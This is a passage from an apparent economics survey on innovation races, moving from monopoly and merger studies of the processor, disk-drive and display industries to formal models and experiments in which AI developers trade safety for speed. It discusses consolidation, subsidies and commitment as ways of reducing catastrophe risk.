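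The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, broke up in 1984 after an antitrust case. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that telecommunications patenting in the United States then increased, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the growth. A study of only the divided company's laboratories would therefore have missed most of the effect. The government had accused AT&T, Bell's parent company, of shutting competitors out of the market. Ending that conduct may have mattered more than dividing the company, especially as AT&T kept its research laboratory, Bell Labs.

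### Calculating what a monopoly would do

Authorities rarely allow mergers that leave only one or two firms, so economists have to model their effects. Goettler and Gordon studied processors for personal computers from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD made about 95% of them. In their model, both firms choose prices and research spending every quarter, and buyers decide when to replace their computers. Goettler and Gordon set the model's unknown values, such as how much buyers care about speed, to reproduce the industry's actual prices, market shares and rate of improvement, and then simulated the industry without AMD.

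The next table gives the results, along with the choices of a planner who maximises the total benefit to buyers and firms. One step improves processor quality by about 20%.

| Arrangement | Industry research spending per quarter | Steps per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | $830 million | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | $1,672 million | 0.624 |
| Planner | $6,672 million | 0.869 |

"Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" (2011) estimates that processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not had to compete with AMD. Prices would also have been 50% higher, leaving buyers worse off by $12 billion a year. Even as a monopolist, Intel would have a reason to innovate because processors do not wear out, so it has to offer better chips than the ones its customers already own. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. A monopolist can also charge more for each improvement.

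The result holds only if that reason is strong. The monopolist would innovate less than the two competitors if first-time buyers arrived fast enough, or if buyers cared much more about quality and less about price. Goettler and Gordon also removed the follower's ability to learn from the leader. In a race between two equally capable firms, the laggard then gives up once it falls seven steps behind, and the leader cuts back its own research, much as in the races with a leader described earlier.

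Intel alone spends twice as much as the two competitors together, but its chips improve only slightly faster. One reason is that when the two competitors are level, success by either advances the best available chip. A lagging firm can also catch up more cheaply by learning from the leader. Spending alone therefore greatly overstates how much a monopoly speeds up progress.

Under both arrangements, firms also spend far less on research than the planner would. In this model, buyers receive 88% of the total benefit when Intel and AMD compete, so the firms earn only a small part of what their research is worth.

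Goettler and Gordon point out that their calculation describes a world in which AMD never existed, with one firm and one product. It does not describe a merger, which would have left Intel with two laboratories. Because AMD was present throughout the period, the data contain no example of Intel working alone, so the 4.2% figure depends on the model being right about a market without AMD.

Igami and Uetake (2020) built a model of the disk drive industry, where the number of manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three between 1996 and 2016. Unlike Goettler and Gordon, they let firms merge. In each period, one randomly chosen firm can innovate, offer to buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on. Firms look ahead when they choose, so a stricter merger policy changes their decisions years before any merger.

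In their model, the incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms increases from one to two or three, then levels off. They explain in the LSE Business Review that a strong firm does not care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, while a weak one expects to leave the market and sees no point in investing.

They then ran the model under different merger policies. The table gives average results for four of these policies. Innovations include catching up with the leader as well as advancing the best technology.

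| Policy | Mergers | Other exits | Innovations | Average level of best technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every merger | 6.08 | 6.22 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| Block if two or fewer firms exist | 4.87 | 7.06 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| Block if three or fewer firms exist | 4.15 | 7.65 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| Block if six or fewer firms exist | 2.66 | 9.03 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

Allowing every merger reduces the number of innovations by about 7% compared with a policy close to current practice. The prospect of selling to a rival attracts a few more entrants, but the later loss of competition outweighs this gain. The strictest policy prevents 1.5 more mergers than current practice, but 1.4 more firms then leave the market in other ways, because blocking a merger does not keep a weak company in business.

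The best technology changes much less than the number of innovations, because many innovations only bring a lagging firm closer to the leader. In a race where only the first discovery matters, the last column is therefore more relevant than the fourth, and it shows a much smaller effect of consolidation.

The best threshold is also uncertain. Bennato and colleagues report that an earlier draft recommended blocking mergers when six or fewer firms remained. In the published article, the usual limit of three is about right. Welfare differs little between these policies, so modest changes in the model can change which threshold is best. It seems more certain that, in this industry, allowing mergers to two firms or one does substantial harm.

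Igami and co-authors (2025) fitted a model to the liquid crystal display industry for 2001 to 2011 and simulated 4,803 possible mergers. The incentive to invest rose in about a third of the mergers that left at least two firms and in about 95% of those that left only one. Nearly all of the simulated mergers reduced total welfare, including those that encouraged investment. The study measured innovation by what firms stood to gain from investing, not by new products.

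Monopoly increases innovation in the processor and display models but not in the disk drive model. All three are careful models of related industries, so their disagreement is a good reason not to apply any one model's result to a different technology.

Fitted models can also separate a firm's conflicting motives. Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why established disk drive makers adopted new products later than entrants did between 1981 and 1998. The established firms had a cost advantage and a strong motive to preempt their rivals, but the replacement effect held them back and explained at least 51% of the delay. This gives empirical support to Reinganum's concern about incumbents, though the size of the effect again depends on a model.

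### Patent races played by volunteers

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the prize and the number of rivals, so neither has to be estimated. Isaac and Reynolds (1988) had participants pay for chances at an uncertain discovery. With more rivals, each participant spent less, but the group spent more in total. Loury's model, in which firms pay at the start, also predicts that each firm spends less when it has more rivals. The experiment does not show whether more rivals would raise or lower effort in an industry where firms pay throughout the race, because the payment rule was part of the design.

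Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied longer races in which players could get ahead or fall behind. In theory, small changes in the rules should determine whether rivalry continues or one player takes a permanent lead. Participants' behaviour changed much less than predicted, which suggests that real players are less sensitive to fine details than equilibrium calculations assume. Participants invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one of them ended up with a lasting lead. This supports the prediction by Grossman and Shapiro and by Harris and Vickers that rivalry is most intense between close competitors.

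Such experiments test how people respond to the incentives in a model. The participants play for small sums and decide alone, while decisions at a research company involve investors, managers and scientists who may disagree. The experimenters also set the cost of research and the chance of success in advance, but nobody knows these at the start of a real race.

### From product cycles to one large discovery

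Chip and disk drive makers sell one improvement after another, and the income from each helps pay for the next. Intel's incentive to innovate as a monopolist comes from having to sell new chips to customers who already own its earlier ones. A sole developer pursuing a single discovery has nothing yet to sell, so it has no such customers. It is more like the sole laboratory in Lee and Wilde's race, which has little reason to hurry. The Intel result is therefore weak evidence that such a developer would speed up after its rivals disappeared.

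Drug research fits the race models more closely, because each project has an uncertain date of success and the winner gets a patent. But a large drug company runs many projects and usually survives losing any one of them. Several drugs for the same disease can also be profitable. When losing would threaten a developer's existence, the gap between winning and losing is much larger than in these data. The race models imply that independent rivals would then spend more, and that common ownership would reduce spending by more.

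The evidence on motives probably generalizes better than the estimates of effect size. Disk drive makers delayed products that would displace their own, and drug companies were more likely to drop projects that overlapped with their own products. A company with profitable products could have the same reason to slow work on a much larger discovery. How much it would slow the work depends on how its current profits compare with what the discovery would earn, and on whether an outsider could still make the discovery first.

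## AI race models in which speed costs safety

In the models so far, a developer had to spend more to go faster. In models of advanced AI, a developer can also go faster by doing less safety work. These models also add shared catastrophe risk, the risk that one developer's system causes a disaster that destroys value for all developers. A race in these models can therefore do great harm even if developers waste no money.

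### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the first well-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, always wins. Only the winner deploys its AI, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

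A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to overtake any completely safe rival if μ is 0.5 but rarely changes the winner if μ is 10.

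The model leaves out research spending and timing. Capability is random, and finishing sooner has no value in itself. A single owner of all the teams would therefore choose complete safety, which also maximizes the teams' joint profit. All the risk in the model comes from business stealing, in which a team that overtakes an equally safe rival gains es and the rival loses the same amount.

### Two teams

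How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when these effects balance:

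es/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If μ is at least 2e, both teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium the more capable team wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Try a rule under which safety is proportional to capability, s = kx. Scores are then (1 − k)x, so cutting safety by ε is as good as having ε/(1 − k) more capability. The benefit is ekx × ε/((1 − k)μ) and the cost is ε × x/μ. Setting them equal gives k = 1/(1 + e), and therefore

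s = x/(1 + e)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so a cut in safety seldom costs them anything.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between them matters. The weaker team could win by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It therefore stays out of contention as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it out:

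s = Δ/e

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far ahead can afford to be careful, while two equal teams take no precautions at all.

### More teams

With n teams, the safety level becomes μ/(en) if no team knows any team's capability, and x/(1 + e(n − 1)) if each team knows only its own. If all capabilities are public, it is still Δ/e, where Δ is now the capability gap between the two best teams. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

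| Weight of capability (μ) | Nothing known: 2 teams | 5 teams | Own capability known: 2 teams | 5 teams | All capabilities known: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 19% | 44% | 23% | 45% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the team faces the added risk from that cut only if it wins, which happens one time in five among five equal teams and one time in two among two. When capabilities are public, adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the two best, which gives the leader more reason to cut safety.

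Risk falls as capability becomes more important (a higher μ), and it rises with enmity. When μ is 2 and each of two teams knows only its own capability, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 19% to 33%.

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but in one cell of the table, where teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, when the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

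In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if teams know only their own capabilities and enmity is below one-seventh, going from two teams to three reduces the risk at every value of μ. This result follows from their formula and is an exception to their claim that more teams will certainly make things worse when μ is low.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends encouraging teams to merge. Its model treats a merger as one fewer random draw of capability, but the effect of a real merger depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which is its lead of 0.2 divided by the enmity. If the top two teams merge and keep the higher capability, the lead grows to 0.5 and the merged team can be completely safe. If the two followers merge, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4 unless pooling their staff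 raises their capability above 0.8. A combined capability of 0.9 would lower the leader's safety level to 0.2.

### Luck and information

It is a strong assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the two-team model but let luck play a part. A team whose score is higher by k wins with probability

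1/(1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 95% chance if m is 6.

Risk generally increases with the decisiveness of the race (m), because cutting corners on safety is pointless if luck decides the outcome. When capabilities are unknown or private, the risk always rises with m unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck.

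Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, teams compete less if they are far apart and much harder if they are close. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. The difference is small when decisiveness is very high, and for a perfectly decisive race with the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% either way.

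As in the original model, the teams are safest when they don't even know their own capabilities. Developers can hardly choose not to know this, so the comparison between private and public information is more useful for policy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending had increased. The United States later went ahead with the first test although some physicists still feared it could ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the change even if decisiveness had stayed the same.

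Another extension lets the loser also affect safety, for example because both sides run dangerous tests before either wins. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If capabilities are unknown, enmity is 1, and the two sides contribute equally to the risk, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered, provided neither would have chosen complete safety in that case. A race in which every developer can cause a disaster is therefore more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues' version with the same number of teams.

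### Paying for safety with computing power

So far safety has cost a team only its position in the race. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety is measured as the odds that it does not cause a disaster:

safety odds = A × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

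Performance equals B × (computing power spent on performance)^β. The constants A and B measure productivity, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. In the main version, any developer, not only the winner, can cause a disaster.

More expensive computing power slows all developers down, but if they are identical, it makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. Doubling the computing power used for both purposes multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, this lowers the odds by 29% when θ is 2 and raises them by 19% when θ is 0.5. In the second case, more expensive computing power would make the race more dangerous. Lower investment in AI is therefore not necessarily safer, because some of the lost investment would have gone into safety.

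Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy can bring the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The other developers become practically unable to compete, and the favoured one can use its cheap computing power for safety. This resembles consolidation, although every developer remains in the race. A small subsidy can instead reduce safety.

Choosing which developer to subsidise is also difficult. Helping a developer that is much more careful than its rivals, meaning that it believes safety takes more resources to achieve, usually reduces the risk, but helping one that is only somewhat more careful often increases it. When better systems are much harder to make safe, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping a less productive one, because evenly matched rivals both put less effort into safety.

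These results come from solving the model numerically for chosen parameter values. Experiments support the assumption that performance rises with computing power in this way. There is much less evidence for the assumption about safety, and the sign of the price effect depends on that assumption.

### Developers who copy what works

The models above assume that developers work out their best choice. Since 2020, The Anh Han and co-authors have instead used evolutionary game theory, in which each developer follows a simple strategy and sometimes switches to one that earns more. If strategy A earns f_A and strategy B earns f_B, a developer using B copies A with probability

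1/(1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B)))

β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. When β is zero, developers copy at random. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. The model predicts how common each strategy will be in the long run.

According to Jensen and colleagues, Han and co-authors (2021) found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

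*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a two-company version of an AI race that people can play. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point for the round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

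The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100 points; if they tie, each gets 50. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe.

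The next table gives expected payoffs for companies that always make the same choice.

| Own choice against rival's | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Two safe companies each earn 59 points, 50 from the tie and 9 from the rounds. A company that switched to Unsafe would win outright and expect 121.6 × (1 − p), which is less than 59 only if p is above about 0.515. Above that threshold, both companies being safe is an equilibrium. Both being unsafe is also an equilibrium until p reaches about 0.921, because a lone safe company loses the race and earns only 5.4. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When p is below about 0.132, both companies earn more if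 both are unsafe than if both are safe.

The threshold for safe play disappears if companies can vary their choices. Against a rival that is always safe, a company can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on. It finishes half a step ahead and wins with very little risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four strategies available, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium when p is 10%, 60% or 90%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies companies copy, the evolutionary model predicts that nearly everyone is unsafe below a p of about 60% and nearly everyone is safe above it.

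### The race with people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play in pairs, with maximum risks of 10%, 60% or 90%. Of these, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The experimenters had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The sharp drop in the evolutionary model also did not appear. To match the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β to 0.01, so low that a company would copy a strategy earning 50 points more only 62% of the time. A model this noisy can fit many patterns of behaviour, so the match is weak support for it.

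Participants responded more clearly to their rivals. In an exploratory regression, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the preregistered regression, which allowed each pair to have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the regression left out participants' first-round choices. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, being further behind was estimated to lower those odds. Theory doesn't settle the question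 either, since in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The setback in this experiment also harms only the company that suffers it, so a cautious participant could avoid all risk by finishing second. That would be impossible if a rival's disaster destroyed value for everyone. Every race had two players, so the experiment did not test the effect of having more competitors.

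### The race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared 60 players from each of seven models with the human data. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
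| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but people varied much more than the copies of most models did. The models also differed in how they reacted to risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never at 90%, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed.

It is unclear how well these models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Among the models tested with different instructions, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised each model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage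 points. The percentages in the table are therefore poor predictions of what the same models would do with other instructions.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies. In each race, copies of the same model played all the companies. The share of Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of companies grew. It was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano.

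The payoffs in these races change with the number of companies, so the races don't isolate the effect of competition. The payoff formula, from Han and co-authors' 2020 model, splits a fixed benefit among the companies in each round and subtracts 1 point from each safe company. When every company is safe, each earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. The differences could also be due to chance, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

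## Whether fewer AI developers would race less

Armstrong and colleagues recommended that AI teams merge, but the teams in their model had no budget to divide and gained nothing by finishing sooner. Two models from 2026 add both features and vary the number of developers directly. In both models, fewer developers make the race safer. The models differ in what they hold fixed when the number of developers changes, and much of the predicted safety gain depends on this assumption.

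### Dividing one pool among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a global catastrophe but delays its arrival. One of the paper's main measures is the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe once somebody has built AGI.

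If the industry's total money, staff and computing power are fixed, dividing them among more firms leads those firms to devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the conditional risk is higher.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share q of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability q. The first firm to build a safe AGI gains 100 and the others gain nothing, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 50. Each firm's discovery rate is q times its resources. If the whole industry put all its resources into speed, its combined discovery rate would be 0.6 a year. The discount rate is 5% a year.

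As in Lee and Wilde's race, a firm that succeeds gives up its place in the race. If that place is worth U, the firm's best choice satisfies

100 − 300q = U

The left-hand side is the value of a little more speed. Being the one to build AGI is worth 100(1 − q) − 50q, or 100 − 150q. The other 150q is subtracted because taking resources away from safety makes the firm's own AGI more dangerous. The equation implies that a firm takes more risk when it expects a lower payoff from the race. An additional rival lowers each firm's expected payoff, so they all take more risk.

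| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed (also the conditional risk) | Expected wait | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Conditional risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10 years | 75 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 6.0 years | 22 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 5.0 years | 0 | 33.3% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 4.7 years | −7 | 35.4% |

The fourth column averages over who builds the AGI and whether it is safe. Going from two firms to one accounts for most of the reduction in risk, while merging six firms into four barely changes the risk.

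### Racing towards an outcome that is bad on average

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive when the number of firms is below a critical level and negative when it is above. The firms still race when the expected payoff is negative.

In the example, the critical size is four. With six firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm's expected payoff is −5.5 if it stays in the race and −13.7 if it quits while the other five continue as before. Quitting delays AGI a little, but the firm remains exposed to the others' mistakes and loses its chance of winning. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

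A firm's leaders could therefore call AGI dangerous, ask for regulation and still invest heavily in building it, without contradicting themselves. Bueno de Mesquita adds in the same article that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The model shows that this behaviour can be rational, but it cannot show what motivates any particular company.

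*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more extreme conclusion, in a separate model of when to deploy AGI, that making a catastrophe worse deters nobody. The loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player chooses when to deploy. In the six-firm example, the loss cancels only partly, because a firm's own carelessness adds to the risk. Raising the loss from 50 to 100 in that example would lower the conditional risk from 35% to about 28%.

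### Why extra resources can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on conditional risk reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris article, extra resources can improve safety, especially when there are few firms.

The last column of the table shows the same pattern. With more resources, AGI comes sooner and firms discount its consequences less. If its arrival is good for them on average, their place in the race becomes more valuable and they have more to lose by taking risks. With six firms, arrival is bad on average, so bringing it closer makes their place in the race worth even less, and they become slightly more reckless. With four firms, arrival is neither good nor bad on average, so extra resources have no effect on the conditional risk.

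Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less careful. They would still delay AGI, which the conditional risk does not account for. A limit could be worthwhile even if it raised the conditional risk, provided that researchers outside the race used the extra years to make AI safer or that people valued the extra time itself.

### Consolidation, commitment and a public project

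Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. Suppose the six firms in the example become two. If the two take over all the resources, the conditional risk falls from 35.2% to 27.6%, and the expected wait rises from 4.7 to 6 years. If the other four firms' resources disappear instead, the risk falls only to 29.7%, and the wait rises to 17 years. Which version is better depends on how much the delay is worth.

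Consolidation would not remove the risk even if it left a single firm with no pressure from rivals. The sole firm in the table accepts a 16.7% chance of catastrophe because it weighs a gain of 100 against only its own loss of 50, and not the loss to the rest of humanity, which could be vastly larger.

A firm may also gain by committing to slower, safer development. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm commits to spending 24.5% on speed instead of 27.6%. The other then lowers its own share to 26.9%, because losing to a careful rival is less dangerous and the race has become more valuable to it. The conditional risk falls to 25.8%. The committed firm's payoff rises only from 17.2 to 17.4, while its rival's rises to 19.2. Once the rival has slowed down, the committed firm would profit from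 speeding up again, so the commitment works only if the firm cannot reverse it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a cautious public project. According to the Harris article, it would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The first claim holds in the example. Suppose a government project has as many resources as the whole private industry and spends 10% of them on speed. It sometimes wins, and the overall conditional risk falls from 27.6% to 24.5% with two private firms and from 35.2% to 29.6% with six.

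The second reason does not hold there. The two private firms raise their spending on speed from 27.6% to 29.5%, because the public project is one more rival that can take the prize. When there are six firms, they hardly react. Private firms would have more reason to be careful if they shared the benefits of a public success, for instance through cheap licences. The rules for access to a public system may therefore matter as much as the decision to build one. According to the paper's summary, consolidation, resource limits, commitment and public entry improve welfare only in some environments.

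### A condition for waiting one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models how a laboratory divides its computing power between capability research and serving customers, after setting aside a fixed 5% for safety work. Faster research is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability.

The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Gan's condition for that choice uses these quantities (V no longer stands for the prize):

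- x is the share of computing power that the laboratory puts into capability research.
- T is the number of months it takes to finish the period, and τ is the number of months it saves per unit increase in x.
- H is the cumulative hazard, the total danger along the way. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).
- N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate.
- Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is what every laboratory is worth at the end, with or without the prize.
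- κ measures how much an early arrival helps in winning the prize. Each month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a given rival by e^κ.

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. Each contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a laboratory that wins the prize with probability p has an expected payoff of

e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Suppose one of N identical laboratories slightly increases its research share. Per unit of increase, it adds H′ to its own cumulative hazard and H′/N to the industry average. The laboratory takes H′/N into account as a proportional loss in its payoff.

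It also finishes τ months sooner. Each month saved is worth r because the reward comes earlier. A month's lead also raises the chance of winning, p, by κp(1 − p). When all N laboratories are level, p is 1/N. Multiplying the increase by the prize, Π, and dividing by the laboratory's expected stake, Π/N + B, then gives κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories together stand to gain.

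In equilibrium the cost equals the benefit:

H′/N = τ × (r + κ(N − 1)π/N)

Multiplying both sides by N and dividing by τ gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is H′/τ, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. Gan calls V the value of a month, and the right-hand side is the hurdle that it must reach before a laboratory will accept the delay.

A joint decision-maker that set the same research share for every laboratory would count the whole hazard, and no laboratory would gain a lead. Its condition is simply V = r. This "common rule" is the joint-profit benchmark for laboratories that all move at the same pace. The hurdle for racing laboratories is the sum of three parts:

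- r, because every laboratory prefers an earlier reward, as a joint owner would
- (N − 1)r, because each laboratory ignores the hazard it creates for the others
- κ(N − 1)π, because a head start takes part of the prize from rivals, which is business stealing

Additional laboratories raise both of the last two parts. A higher hurdle speeds up research as long as the value of a month rises with the research share. That condition holds in Gan's main calibration, but not under every assumption about the danger.

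### Two, three and four laboratories

The next table applies the condition to Gan's main case. The hurdles are in percent per month, where a hurdle of 1% means that a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

| | Discounting | Ignored hazard | Contest for the prize | Total hurdle | Share of computing in research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
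| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five laboratories | 0.25 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Four laboratories already put everything except the 5% for safety into research, so a fifth changes nothing.

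The row for three laboratories is an input to the model, not a prediction. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. He imposes the 50% research share and sets κ at 0.075 so that three racing laboratories choose it. With that value, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, which gives it a 55% chance of the prize against two rivals who are level with each other. He also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, the discount rate is 3% a year and the prize is half of the industry's final value. The other rows show what the same assumptions imply for different numbers of laboratories.

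The common rule is close to a halt in capability research. It makes sense for the laboratories because, at this discount rate, waiting an extra 51 months reduces the discounted reward by only about 12%, while their chance of surviving to collect it rises from 25% to 94%. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best version would have a research share of 7.7% and a 47% probability of catastrophe. Much of the gain from coordination therefore depends on being able to wait for years. Gan's calculation leaves out customers and everyone else who might gain from faster progress or suffer from a catastrophe.

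Delay helps only if safety knowledge improves in the meantime. At a research share of 50%, each extra month removes about 10.8% of the hazard through better knowledge and adds about 2.6% through longer exposure to dangerous systems. If safety research produced no new knowledge, an extra month would have negative value, and neither racing laboratories nor a joint owner would slow down.

Spending more on safety reduces the danger less than one would expect, because the laboratories respond by going faster. If every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, it would put all the rest into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6% instead of 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

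### How much of the racing comes from the prize

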